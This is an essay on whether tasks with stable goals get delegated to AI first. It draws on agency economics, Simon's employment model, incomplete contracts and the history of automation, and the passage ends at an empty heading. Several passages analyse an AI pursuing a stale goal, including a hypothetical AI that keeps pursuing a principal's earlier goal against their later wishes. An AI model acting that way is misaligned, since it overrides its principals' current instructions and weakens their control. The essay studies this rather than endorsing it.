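# Stability of the principal's preferences as a predictor of what gets delegated to AI

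## What is a stable goal, and what is it supposed to predict?

Delegation means handing over a task together with some of the decisions it involves. An employer delegates payroll to a clerk, and a couple delegate the plan of their new kitchen to a designer. Either could now give part of that work to an AI system. The employer's goal, correct pay for everyone, will almost certainly be the same at the end of the month as at the beginning, but the couple may ask for an island and then, after seeing the drawing, decide they would rather have a table.

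One hypothesis about how AI spreads through work is that people hand over tasks with settled goals before tasks whose goals are still changing. If it is right, it helps predict which work AI systems take on. It also matters for safety, since a system that works for hours without supervision can keep pursuing something its principal no longer wants. The hypothesis needs testing because early automation could have other explanations. Payroll, for example, has a stable goal, but it is also repetitive and fairly easy to check, and either of those facts could explain why it was automated early.

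### Principals and agents

The vocabulary of principals and agents comes from economics and law. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service that "involves delegating some decision making authority to the agent". Someone who types a sum into a calculator hands over work but no decisions, so the calculator is not an agent in this sense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws a similar line for AI systems, reserving the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a simple software subroutine would handle.

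Jensen and Meckling were worried about the agent's self-interest. They counted three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and whatever the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones. They treated the principal's interest as fixed and the agent as the one who strays from it. But a gap also opens when the principal revises the goal, so an agent loyal to what the principal asked for on Monday can still be wrong by Wednesday.

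Agency law deals with this case more directly. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that under US common law the agent acts subject to the principal's control, and the principal can still issue new instructions after the handover. The agent must interpret all instructions as the principal would reasonably want when the agent acts. A human agent who carries out last week's instruction, knowing that the principal has since changed their mind, has therefore failed in a duty.

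AI developers have borrowed the terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "principals" for the parties Claude serves: the company itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the end users. A single AI system may therefore have several principals at once, which is one of the ways a goal can change.

A goal here is the standard the principal would use to accept or reject the result. A stable goal is one the principal does not change between handing over the task and accepting the result. Goal revision is any change in what the principal wants while the task is under way. A stale goal is one the agent still pursues after the principal has dropped or changed it.

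### Why instructions change

A principal can send new instructions without revising the goal. A principal might send new instructions for at least four reasons, only three of which amount to goal revision.

A goal is most plainly unstable when the principal changes their mind. *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, an essay on AI and employment in The Argument, describes a lawyer who is ready to settle a trust case between siblings when the client suddenly decides to go to court. The draft settlement is now useless, even if the lawyer did excellent work. The lawyer also can't overrule the client. *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, a rule in Minnesota's code of conduct for lawyers published by the state's Office of the Revisor of Statutes, leaves the objectives to the client, including whether to settle, and only requires the lawyer to consult the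 client about the means.

Kitchen design is a little different. The couple had no view until they saw the island on paper, so the draft produced their goal rather than changing a clear preference for a table. Interior designers seem to plan for this. O*NET's *Interior Designers*, a profile in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, also covers kitchen designers. Its task list has the designer confer with the client about budget, preferences and purpose near the start, and later present the design for approval.

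The couple may have wanted a table from the start, in which case they didn't revise their goal. A rough test is to imagine asking them on the first day. If they would have said "table" and had just forgotten to mention it, the goal was stable and the instruction was incomplete. The problem is then specification cost, the effort it takes a principal to state a goal well enough for the agent to act on it. If they would have said "island" and meant it, the goal has changed.

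Bargaining between principals can also change a goal, even when nobody's private wishes change. If one partner wants storage and the other wants light, the brief they give their designer is a compromise. When they renegotiate it, the designer sees a revised goal, although each partner, asked separately, would report wanting the same thing as before. The same can happen in a settlement between siblings if the lawyer represents more than one of them.

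Changed circumstances are the exception. O*NET's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* lists keeping up with changes in tax and deduction law among the clerk's tasks. When the government raises a deduction, the clerk must withhold a different amount from every paycheck, and the employer may well send an instruction to do so. But the employer's goal is still lawful, accurate pay. An agent who knew that goal and read the new law could have worked out the new instruction without asking anyone. The most useful test of the four cases is probably whether the new instruction follows from the old goal and the new facts. If it does, the goal has not changed.

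The Minnesota rule makes the same distinction. A client may authorise a lawyer in advance to take specific action without further consultation. According to the official comment, the lawyer may rely on that authority unless circumstances change materially, and the client may also revoke it at any time. A lawyer who watched only the facts of the case would therefore notice a change in circumstances but miss a revocation.

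In practice, it can be hard to tell a new goal from a change of circumstances. Suppose the client chose court because a newly found letter made victory likely. If all the client ever wanted was the largest share of the trust after costs, only the circumstances have changed, and a good lawyer might have recommended court unprompted. If the client had wanted peace with a brother and now wants a judge to declare him a cheat, that is a new goal. The essay gives no reason for the client's decision, but the natural reading is that the client now wants something else, which makes the hypothetical a case of goal revision.

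How stable a goal seems depends on how specifically it is described. "Make the client happy" never changes, but "withhold this many dollars" changes all the time. Defining the goal by the standard for accepting the result helps, because the employer would reject pay slips that followed last year's law, while "make the client happy" would not have told the designer what to draw. Someone still has to judge which changed instructions reflect a changed goal, so anyone who simply counts changed instructions in a log of emails or AI conversations will overcount goal revisions.

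### What a stable goal is not

The fourth example is proving a stated theorem. This goal is about as stable as goals get, because the statement is written down and a proof either establishes it or doesn't. If the statement turns out to be false, the mathematician may want a weaker theorem instead, which would be a revision of the goal. Comparing this example with the other three shows that stability is distinct from properties that often accompany it.

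| Task | Is the goal stable? | Is it routine? | Is it easy to check? | Is it easy to describe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a payroll | Usually | Largely | Mostly | The rules are long, but they carry over from month to month |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | No | Yes, if the proof is in a form a computer can verify | Yes |
| Redesigning a kitchen | Often not | No | The client can tell on seeing the design | No |
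| Settling the trust dispute | No | No | Whether it settled, yes; whether the terms were good, no | Yes, before and after the change |

A routine task is one that a person or machine can do by following explicit rules, whoever sets the goal. Payroll comes close, and 85 percent of the payroll clerks in the O*NET survey called repeating the same tasks extremely important to their job. Proving a new theorem isn't routine, because no set of rules reliably leads from the statement to a proof, but the goal stays fixed. A task can also be routine while its goal changes. Working out the list of cabinets from a finished kitchen plan is routine, but the designer has to redo it every time the couple move the sink.

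The trust dispute shows that a goal can be easy to describe without being stable. "Settle with my sister" is a complete instruction in four words, and "take her to court" is just as short. The client can state either goal clearly, but the first instruction became out of date when the client's goal changed. The essay in The Argument conflates several things here. Its central idea, "messiness", covers ambiguous instructions and unclear outputs, which are properties of a task on the day someone hands it over. A task can have no messiness and still change completely on the second day.

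In the essay's main example of AI failure, Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine as a small business. Claude gave away stock to customers who claimed to have discount codes, among other mistakes, and lost money for months. The goal was profit throughout, and Claude failed to hold on to it. The example is therefore about the agent's competence and, again, not about the stability of the principal's preferences. An agent could have the opposite fault and hold on to a goal so well that it misses the principal's change of mind.

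Ease of checking is how little effort someone needs to tell reliably whether a result meets the goal. It is the property hardest to separate from stability, because checking work against today's goal is of little use to the principal if the goal will be different next week. But a goal can have one property without the other. Anyone can check whether the siblings have signed a settlement, yet the client stopped wanting one. A long proof in ordinary prose can take experts months to check, even though its goal stays the same.

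### The hypothesis

The testable hypothesis is that, among tasks of similar difficulty, stakes and ease of checking, principals delegate earlier and with less supervision the tasks whose goals they revise less often.

The conditions at the start of the hypothesis matter most, because they keep differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of goal stability. Without them, payroll going to machines before kitchen design would count as support for the hypothesis, even though payroll is also easier to program. The theorem example would count against it if AI systems took a long time to prove anything interesting, even though the delay would reflect the difficulty of mathematics, not the stability of the goal.

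The likelihood that a goal will change has received little attention as a variable. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegating it, but this is not among them. The list does include complexity, criticality and verifiability, which correspond closely to the three conditions above. The nearest entry to goal stability is subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference, as in designing a compelling logo. But a subjective preference can also be stable, as when a client always wants the same colour. Tomašev and colleagues later include changed objectives among the events that should make a delegator reconsider who does what, along with events such as an outage in an outside service. In their framework, then, delegators deal with goal revision once it happens. The hypothesis is that principals respond to the likelihood of revision in advance,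 when they decide whether to delegate at all.

Several findings would count against the prediction that tasks with stable goals are delegated to AI first. The most direct would be that, among well-matched tasks, those with frequently revised goals went to AI just as early and with just as little supervision. It would be equally damaging if tasks with stable goals went first in the raw data but the difference vanished among tasks that are equally easy to check. Goal stability would then be a proxy for ease of checking. The relationship could also be reversed. An AI system that draws ten kitchens in a minute is very useful to people who don't know what they want, so they might turn to it before people who do.

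A defender of the hypothesis could explain away that last possibility by treating each drawing as its own task ("show me this layout with the sink on the left"), with a goal that stayed the same for the minute it took. Any work can be divided into tasks small enough to have stable goals, so this defense would work against any counterexample. To rule it out, the comparison has to keep the size of the task fixed. Redesigning a kitchen counts as one task, from the first conversation to the approved plan, however many prompts it takes.

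A principal has more time for second thoughts during a three-month task than during one that lasts an afternoon, so a fair comparison of revision counts needs tasks of similar length. Delegation also affects the count. Principals have less time to change their minds when an agent works faster, but they change them more readily when drafts are easy to produce. Ideally, one would measure how often principals revised a task's goal before AI could do the task, then check whether they later delegated it.

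No standard dataset seems to contain that measure. The most likely source is O*NET, the Department of Labor database behind the payroll and kitchen examples, which covers 923 occupations and groups their tasks into broader kinds of work activity. Its current release contains 18,838 task statements, with ratings for importance, relevance and frequency, but not for whether the goal tends to change midway. O*NET also surveys working conditions, and one item, "Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals", measures workers' freedom to set goals. In the profiles, 40 percent of payroll clerks and 56 percent of interior designers answered "some freedom", but these figures don't show how often an employer or client changed their mind.

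The word "first" is also ambiguous. It can refer to dates, meaning that principals begin delegating stable tasks in an earlier year than unstable ones. It can refer to quantity, meaning that at any given moment principals delegate a larger share of their stable tasks than of their unstable ones. Or it can refer to latitude, meaning how much the agent may decide before someone looks at the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe a range from narrow tasks done to a strict specification to open-ended tasks in which the agent sets its own sub-goals.

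These readings can give different answers for the same task. Kitchen clients might start using AI early and use it constantly, but still approve every drawing themselves. Kitchen design would then rank high by date and quantity but low by latitude. A mathematician might wait years for a system good enough to attempt the theorem, then let it work unsupervised for a week. Latitude probably matters most for identifying where an AI might act on a stale goal, because a principal who looks at every draft can catch the mistake early.

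## Why would an unsettled goal keep a task in human hands?

People who don't yet know what they want can still hire help, provided they can decide later what the helper should do. Simon (1951) modeled this idea mathematically in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* to explain why firms hire employees instead of buying each piece of work at an agreed price. The explanation depends on uncertainty about the best action, and it changes when the worker is an AI system.

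### Buying a result or hiring a worker

Simon compared sales contracts with employment contracts. In a sales contract, the buyer promises a sum of money and the seller promises one specific thing, such as a finished building. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the boss choose the action later, but only within what Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". A clerk who expects to type and file, for example, hasn't agreed to repaint the office. 鵜野 (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* (a detailed Japanese review of Simon's model), points out that a seller of goods has no interest in what the buyer does with them afterwards, while an employee cares a lot about what the boss will ask for.

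Suppose we measure everything in money. The boss gets F(x) − w, where x is the action the worker performs, F(x) is what that action is worth to the boss, and w is the wage. The worker gets w − C(x), where C(x) is how much the worker minds doing x. The wage cancels when we add the two, leaving F(x) − C(x). So if both sides know F and C when they sign, neither gains by leaving anything open. They should agree on a sales contract, which specifies the action with the largest total and a wage they negotiate.

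Suppose nobody knows F(x) yet. The two sides could write a sales contract for whichever action looks best on average. Or they could fix the wage, agree on a set of acceptable actions, and let the boss choose once F(x) is known. For example, suppose typing is worth $100 a day to the boss, and filing will be worth either $40 or $140 with equal chances, for an average of $90. Under a sales contract, the boss would buy typing and get $100. A boss with an employee would order filing when it is worth $140 and typing when it isn't, for an average of $120. If filing were worth either $85 or $95, its average would still be $90, but the boss would never choose it, so the right to choose later would be worth nothing.

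Simon derived the general version for a worker who doesn't mind which of two actions the boss picks. The employment contract's advantage grows as the value of either action becomes more uncertain and as the gap between their expected values narrows.

The worker's dislikes reduce the advantage of the employment contract. Say the clerk hates filing and would need an extra $30 to be as well off as when typing. On a good filing day, the switch gains the boss $40 and costs the clerk $30, so the employment contract is still better overall, by $5 a day on average. If the clerk would need $60, the switch leaves them $20 worse off overall, but the boss would order it anyway because the wage no longer depends on the choice. They would do better to keep filing out of the contract, which is how an area of acceptance arises in the model. As 鵜野 explains, a boss whom the worker trusted to take such dislikes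 into account could get the same work for a lower wage.

A principal with a settled goal can buy a fixed action, even from a machine that performs only that action. If the goal is unsettled, the principal wants a worker they can redirect, and before software could take instructions in ordinary language, that usually meant a person. But the boss in Simon's model delegates only the labour and keeps the decision. The couple redesigning their kitchen might have a designer draw all week and still choose between the island and the table themselves.

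### An employee with no objections

An AI system accepts nearly any instruction without any loss to itself, which in Simon's model amounts to setting C(x) to zero for every action. Keeping the choice open is then never worse than fixing the action in advance, and it's better whenever another action might turn out best. There is also no reason to leave any action out of the contract. An area of acceptance still exists because developers train their systems to refuse some requests, but the developer sets it and a user usually can't widen it by paying more.

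If people kept tasks with unsettled goals away from machines because machines were hard to redirect, AI removes much of that obstacle. On its face, Simon's model therefore counts against the hypothesis that people will delegate tasks with stable goals to AI first.

It does give people a reason to keep the decisions, though. In an extension of the model, Simon asked which terms the two sides should write down and which they should leave to one side's discretion. According to 鵜野, they should write a term down when their interests clash sharply over it or when there is little doubt about the best choice. Otherwise, the side that suffers more from a wrong choice should decide. A human designer may care more than the client about which afternoons to work, so the designer picks them. By that argument, an AI would decide nothing, since it doesn't suffer from any choice. A principal needs another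 reason to let an AI decide something, such as the AI's better information or the value of the principal's own time.

Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, disputes Simon's account of employment. An independent IT specialist will work on a client's database instead of the website if that's what the client needs, just as an employed one would. But the contractor can decline or ask for a surcharge, while the employee has promised to be available. Raith finds no systematic advantage for authority in adapting to change. Authority also costs the employer money because dismissal is the only sanction for disobedience, so the wage has to exceed the worker's costs by enough to make the job worth keeping.

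A firm doesn't have to pay such a premium for an AI system or give it a full day's work. Raith argues that firms bundle several tasks into one job partly because they will pay a regular wage only to people who always have something to do. A firm that pays for AI by usage can take a single task out of the bundle and leave the rest with the employee. This seems important for the hypothesis because many jobs contain some tasks with settled goals and some without. An employer who needed a person for the unsettled tasks used to have little reason to move the others, but can now give them to AI.

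Simon's model leaves out the effort and waste of changing course. In the model, the boss learns what is best and gives the order, and the worker carries it out. Nobody has to notice that the old instruction no longer holds, explain the new one, or throw away half-finished work. If unsettled goals still keep tasks from AI, that effort and waste are the most likely reason.

### Paying for the design or paying for the changes

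The same costs determine whether a sales contract is as rigid as Simon assumed. MacLeod (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of the Grossman-Hart Model*, points out that the parties can always agree to change the contract later. If changing it is free, they will do so whenever a better action turns up, so it no longer matters which contract they started with, and the trade-off in Simon's model disappears. An unstable goal is therefore a problem only to the extent that revising the contract is costly.

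*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) centres a theory of building contracts on this expense. A buyer can pay for a comprehensive design before work begins, which leaves fewer gaps to argue over, or start from a rougher design and pay to renegotiate when gaps appear.

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps any savings and so has a strong incentive to hold costs down, but every change to the plan means bargaining over a new price. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, which gives the contractor little incentive to economise but leaves the two sides less to fight about when the plan changes. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost-plus is better for more complex projects. An earlier version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), also argued that buyers of more complex products do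 better to produce them in-house.

Much of this applies to AI. A user can put effort into a comprehensive design, by writing a ten-page specification before starting an agent, or into renegotiation, by typing one line and correcting the result. AI services that charge by usage are also rather like cost-plus contracts, since the user pays for the computation whether or not the draft was any good, and nobody has to agree on a new price for another attempt. By this reasoning, projects that are likely to need changes are better suited to a pay-as-you-go AI than to a system built for one fixed purpose.

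The theory is about complexity, however, so it bears more directly on specification cost than on the stability of goals. A better drawing would save the buyer of a hospital from finding out late that the oxygen pipes cross the air ducts, but it would do nothing for someone who orders a garden shed and then decides on a greenhouse. (Economists have since measured what renegotiation costs on real projects, and it is substantial.)

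In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI by treating the objective that designers give a system as an incomplete contract. A complete contract would align the agent with the principal in every possible state of the world. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to language models and argues that nobody can write a complete contract, because there are too many real situations to list and people can't fully translate their values into a reward function, the formula that scores a model's outputs during training.

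Human contracts have gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that law and culture fill many of them with implied terms. For example, a kitchen designer's contract doesn't need a clause about leaving room for the oven door to open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

This helps a lot with incomplete instructions and much less with goal revision. No one can tell from custom whether a particular couple will stop wanting a kitchen island, but custom and law do supply procedures for finding out, such as showing clients the drawing before ordering the stone. DeMott describes another in agency law, the duty to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want at the time of acting. An AI system that had learned everything people usually want from kitchens, but none of these procedures, could fill every gap in the instructions sensibly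 and still build an island the couple no longer wanted.

### How many changes can a principal afford?

A simple calculation puts the costs together. Its numbers are an illustration, not data from any study.

Suppose that delegating a task saves the principal s dollars a month, and that the goal changes λ times a month. Each change costs K to restate the goal for the agent, plus L for the work the agent does on the stale goal before anyone notices. A person doing the task would also need telling, and might also waste some work, so K and L count only what the agent costs in excess of a person. Delegation pays if the savings exceed the cost of the changes, s > λ(K + L), or equivalently if

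λ < s / (K + L).

With s set at $1,000, we can compare a machine that an engineer has to rebuild for each new goal with an AI system that takes a new prompt.

| Agent | Restating the goal (K) | Work on the stale goal (L) | Most changes at which delegation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built machine | $12,000 | $450 | About one a year |
| The same machine, with stale work caught sooner | $12,000 | $225 | About one a year |
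| Prompted AI | $50 | $450 | Two a month |
| Prompted AI, if restating were free | $0 | $450 | 2.2 a month |
| Prompted AI, with stale work caught sooner | $50 | $225 | 3.6 a month |

The machine's limit comes almost entirely from K. A goal has to last a little over a year for the savings to cover the next rebuild, and catching stale work sooner barely raises the limit. The prompted AI's limit depends mostly on L. Making the prompt free raises it by only about a tenth, while halving L raises it by four-fifths. As K falls toward zero, the limit approaches s/L, and only a lower L or a bigger saving can raise it further.

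L depends on how long the agent works before anyone notices the change, so supervision can reduce it. Suppose the principal spends $200 a month of their time checking the AI's work, and that this cuts L from $450 to $100. Delegation then saves $800 a month before counting changes, and each change costs $150, so delegation pays up to 5.3 changes a month. Below about 0.6 changes a month, checking costs more than it saves, and the principal does best to leave the AI alone. Between 0.6 and 5.3, the principal does best to check the AI's work, and above 5.3, to keep the task. This arithmetic supports the latitude form of the hypothesis better than it supports the claim that principals keep tasks with changing goals entirely to themselves.

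Some losses are much larger than $450. If an AI signs a settlement after the client has decided to go to court, the client may not be able to undo it. If the loss L is $50,000 and the other numbers are the same as for the prompted AI, delegation pays only if the goal changes less than about once in four years. A cheap prompt doesn't change that threshold. Principals could still have the AI draft the settlement and then sign it themselves.

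The calculation also depends on K + L being positive, which it might not be. Suppose a human designer charges $600 to redraw a kitchen and an AI does it for $50 worth of the client's time. K is then −$550. If L is $450, each change of mind makes the AI $100 more attractive compared with the designer, so the people with the least settled goals gain the most from switching to the AI. This is probably the most serious theoretical objection to the hypothesis, and it applies where drafts are cheap and mistakes are easy to discard. L depends heavily on how well AI agents notice and absorb a revision, which is an empirical question.

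### When the agent knows more

Often it is the agent who finds out what to do next, whereas the discussion so far has assumed it is the principal. *Contract Complexity, Incentives and the Value of Delegation* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997) compares firms that keep all contracting at the centre with firms that leave it to a manager. When the manager does the contracting, the centre loses some control, but decisions can respond to things only the manager knows, and sometimes this flexibility is worth more than the lost control. Political scientists similarly argue that a legislature that can't foresee how a rule will work out has reason to leave the details to an expert agency, especially one that wants roughly what the legislature wants. They call this preference for like-minded agents the "ally principle".

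On this view, uncertainty is a reason to delegate more. The view mostly concerns uncertain circumstances rather than unsettled goals, so it conflicts with the hypothesis less than it seems to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a model that helps explain why uncertain circumstances favor delegation while unsettled goals discourage it.

In the model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. The agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their preferences match. If the principal keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal. Leaving aside the cost of her own research,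 she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she gives up the right to decide, an informed agent picks the option he prefers, and her information matters only when he has none. Her expected payoff is then eαB + (1 − e)EB. This is eE(1 − α)B lower than if she had kept the right, provided neither changes how hard they look. So she loses only when both are informed and they disagree.

In an invented example, B is $100 and e is 0.8. When tax law changes, an employer may have only a 10 percent chance of working out the consequences (E = 0.1), while the payroll agent wants nearly the same outcome as the employer (α = 0.9). Giving up the decision costs the employer 80 cents. When a couple lose interest in an island, they are certain of it (E = 1), and an agent who still prefers the island might deliver only 30 percent of what they could have had (α = 0.3). Giving up the decision costs them $56. Unlike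 a change in the law, a change of mind itself lowers α, and principals are usually the best informed about it.

Payroll therefore fits both accounts. Its goal is stable, but its rules change often enough that an employer might be glad to leave them to someone who keeps up with them. A dataset that didn't separate changes in goals from changes in rules could easily show that people delegate "unstable" tasks first.

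Aghion and Tirole also found that agents look harder for good projects when the principal gives up the right to overrule them. An AI system doesn't obviously need that encouragement, so a principal can keep the right without reducing the system's effort. But the right may not give her much control. A principal with too many decisions to follow ends up approving proposals she hasn't looked into, which Aghion and Tirole describe as the agent having real authority without formal authority. AI systems can produce proposals much faster than anyone can read them, so a principal might formally approve every step and still miss the one based on something she no longer wants.

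### Delegating in order not to change one's mind

Some principals delegate because they expect to change their minds and would rather not. The standard example in economics is Kenneth Rogoff's conservative central banker, from 1985. A government wants low inflation, but once firms and unions have set wages on that basis, it is tempted to allow a burst of inflation that would raise employment for a while. Firms and unions expect this and set higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff's solution is to hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker also does too little for employment when the economy suffers a shock, so the government should avoid appointing someone who cares about inflation alone.

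Here an unstable goal is the reason for delegating, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This exception is fairly narrow, because it requires a principal who disapproves in advance of what they will want later, as dieters and governments before elections sometimes do. It doesn't apply to the couple, who don't see a future preference for a table as a temptation to resist.

Delegating as a form of commitment also requires an agent who can refuse. A statute can give a central bank that power. Ordinary agents can't bind their principals in this way, since the principal can issue new instructions or revoke the agent's authority at any time, as a client can with a lawyer under the Minnesota rule. An AI that accepts any instruction is a particularly weak form of commitment, because a saver who tells it in January to keep them away from their savings can cancel that instruction in February.

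To make the commitment hold, a developer would have to build an AI that keeps pursuing the principal's January goal against their February wishes. This could be what the principal wanted, but the AI would have to distinguish a moment of weakness from a genuine change of mind, and the principal would give the same instruction in both cases.

### One kind of decision or all of them

How closely an agent must share its principal's goals depends on how many kinds of decisions it makes. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study a principal and an agent who each maximise expected utility but may have different beliefs and values. They prove that a principal who would rationally let the agent make any decision must view it as nearly perfectly aligned. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and values, she would have to adopt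 its preferences between actions.

Letting the agent make one kind of decision is much less demanding. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an underconfident weather forecaster. The principal is certain it will rain when the forecast is 60 percent, and certain it won't when the forecast is 40. If a bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, the forecaster will turn it down even on days when the principal, hearing the forecast, would accept. But a principal with no information of her own should still let the forecaster handle bets on rain, because her own guess wouldn't do better at any price.

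Misalignment can outweigh knowledge even within one kind of decision. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 2, so she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but he overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, at random. Over the twelve cases, Alice averages 1.92 if Bob chooses, slightly less than if she decides alone. (The paper reports a wider gap on its own scoring measure, but the total there omits two of the gains in its table.) If Bob valued the box exactly as she does, she would average 2.33. His error could represent an out-of-date idea of how much Alice wants what is in the box.

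An agent can also make up for misalignment by having better options. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Bob has access to two good boxes that Alice can't open, so she would pay him a fee to choose for her. A client might prefer an AI that slightly misreads their taste but can show them a hundred kitchens.

Alice's values stay the same throughout the paper. If they could change, the gap between delegating one kind of decision and delegating all of them would probably widen. An agent with authority over everything would have to keep up with every change in her values, while an agent that makes one kind of decision would only have to keep up with the changes that affect it. Alice can also choose to delegate in an area where she rarely changes her mind.

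A stable goal also makes it easier to learn whether an agent deserves trust. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could delegate repeatedly, watch the results, and settle on whoever does best. This works in their preliminary simulations, which they find unsurprising because each option has a fixed expected reward. When goals change, the expected reward changes too. An employer can judge a payroll system on a year of pay slips that all had to meet the same standard. If a client has wanted something different every month, the AI's success in March is weaker evidence about April. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, so a principal with a changeable goal and a lot to lose would have little experience for deciding how far to trust an AI.

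## Did earlier automation wait for goals to settle?

An owner who pays a lot to set up a machine for one goal needs to keep that goal long enough to recover the cost. Most machines before AI were expensive to redirect, so we should find that owners waited for their goals to settle before automating. We can test this on five cases: car making, industrial process control, telephone switching, share trading, and the weaving and metal-cutting machines that engineers built for changing patterns. For each, we need to know whether the goal was stable before the machine came, which part of the work people automated first, and who kept the right to change the goal.

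### Cars

Between 1905 and 1909, the Ford Motor Company developed and sold five different engines, ranging from two to six cylinders. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, describes a flexible factory where craftsmen built these engines with general-purpose tools. The company then settled on the Model T, and within 15 years was making two million of its engines a year.

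According to Potter (2025), in *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*, Ford began to buy or build dozens of special-purpose tools after it had chosen to concentrate on a single model. The Henry Ford (2020), a museum that displays one of these tools, describes it as a milling machine from 1912 that cut the undersides of 15 Model T engine blocks in one batch, with semi-skilled workers loading and unloading it. The machine would have been little use for an engine of another shape.

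In the 1970s, Utterback and William Abernathy turned histories like this one into a general model. When a product is new, nobody knows which features buyers will care about. Utterback calls this "target uncertainty", and it is close to what an unstable goal means here. Firms change the product often and rely on skilled people with flexible tools. As makers and buyers gain experience, one "dominant design" emerges, and firms automate some steps while workers still do the steps in between. Eventually competition shifts to price, and firms build mostly automatic equipment around the settled design. For example, the main inventions behind the tungsten light bulb were in place by 1909. By 1955, manufacturers had replaced a process of more than 11 operations with a single machine and a few attendants, and cut direct labour from 3 minutes a bulb to 0.18.

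The model makes the same prediction as the hypothesis, but other things also change as a design settles. Clark (1985) notes in *Interaction of design hierarchies* that performance criteria become more clearly specified as a design becomes standard, so the goal gets easier to state as it stops changing. Production volume also rises, and Potter thinks this made Ford's special-purpose machinery affordable. In 1914, when Ford made about 200,000 cars, cutting one minute of work per car saved more than 3,300 hours of labour. A firm with an equally settled design but only 500 customers would have had no use for a machine that milled 15 engine blocks at a time.

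The Model T's details kept changing, too. Ford replaced brass lamps with cheaper iron and steel ones, simplified the axle housing and removed a water pump that proved unnecessary. These changes mostly followed from a goal that stayed the same, which was to build a cheap and sturdy car for a mass market.

Henry Ford could have changed that goal, but for a long time he didn't. Invention & Technology's *Henry Ford’s Big Flaw* describes how he became the company's sole owner in 1919 and dismissed creative people who disagreed with him, while the firm grew less attentive to what was happening outside it. General Motors, by contrast, changed its models every year. Baudin (2014) credits William Knudsen, who had worked for Ford, with a system at Chevrolet that could complete the yearly change in a few weeks. When Ford finally replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, retooling took nine months.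 WardsAuto puts the changeover at six months and the lost sales at a reported $1 million a day, but adds that Ford shut down production before he had developed a successor, so the machinery explains only part of the delay.

Chevrolet is a difficult case for the hypothesis because its managers mass-produced a car that they fully intended to change. But they knew when each change was coming, unlike the client in a trust dispute, and they didn't have to change the whole car. Utterback reports that body plants were flexible and changed continuously, while engine plants changed only occasionally and all at once. Carmakers used some of their most rigid equipment to make engines, so the heaviest automation went to the part of the car that changed least. That is good evidence for the hypothesis unless engines changed rarely because the equipment was so rigid.

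### Process control

Around 1887, a worker at Nobel's explosives factory in Ardeer, Scotland, sat on a one-legged stool to watch over nitroglycerine production. If he dozed off, he fell over and woke up. The Chemical Engineer's *Taking a Look Back at Control* describes the arrangement as a control system with an alarm.

Automatic controllers took over much of this kind of watching. A controller measures something, such as the temperature of a tank, compares it with a chosen value, the set point, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes an early example, a furnace regulator by Cornelius Drebbel, who died in 1633. It had screws for altering the set point. According to Bennett's *Development of the PID Controller* (1993), simple regulators for temperature, pressure and flow were widely used by the end of the nineteenth century.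 American industry's use of instruments grew rapidly after the First World War. Bennett estimates that manufacturers sold more than 75,000 automatic controllers in the United States between 1925 and 1935, most of them simple on-off devices.

The goal, say keeping a tank at 80 degrees, typically stays the same while the controller works, but circumstances change, as when cold liquid enters the tank or the steam pressure drops. People automated the response to those disturbances first and left the choice of temperature to an operator. The controller needs no information about why anyone wants 80 degrees, because it never has to determine whether they still do.

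Early controllers also performed poorly when the operator changed the set point, the value the controller was meant to hold. Bennett explains that one electrical type from Leeds & Northrup had to run its motor slowly to avoid instability, so it responded slowly to a new set point. Many makers of air-powered controllers recommended splitting the flow of steam between two valves. The controller worked one, and a person adjusted the other by hand whenever the set point or the load on the process changed a lot. The machine therefore did the steady work while the person handled large changes, including changes in load that had nothing to do with anyone's preferences. The size of a change mattered as well as its source.

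By 1939 the best controllers responded to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error was changing. Bissell dates two of the earliest computer installations to 1959, at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and 1960, at a Monsanto ammonia plant in Luling, Louisiana. In such systems, ordinary controllers still ran the individual processes while a computer monitored and optimised them. A temperature that had been the operator's goal could now be a means to something else, such as higher output, and a computer could help choose it, though people still decided what the plant was for.

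So for a controller to be worth buying, the set point had to hold long enough that most of the work was correcting disturbances, but it didn't have to be permanent. A more direct test would compare plants by how often they changed their settings, which Bennett's history doesn't do.

### Telephone switching

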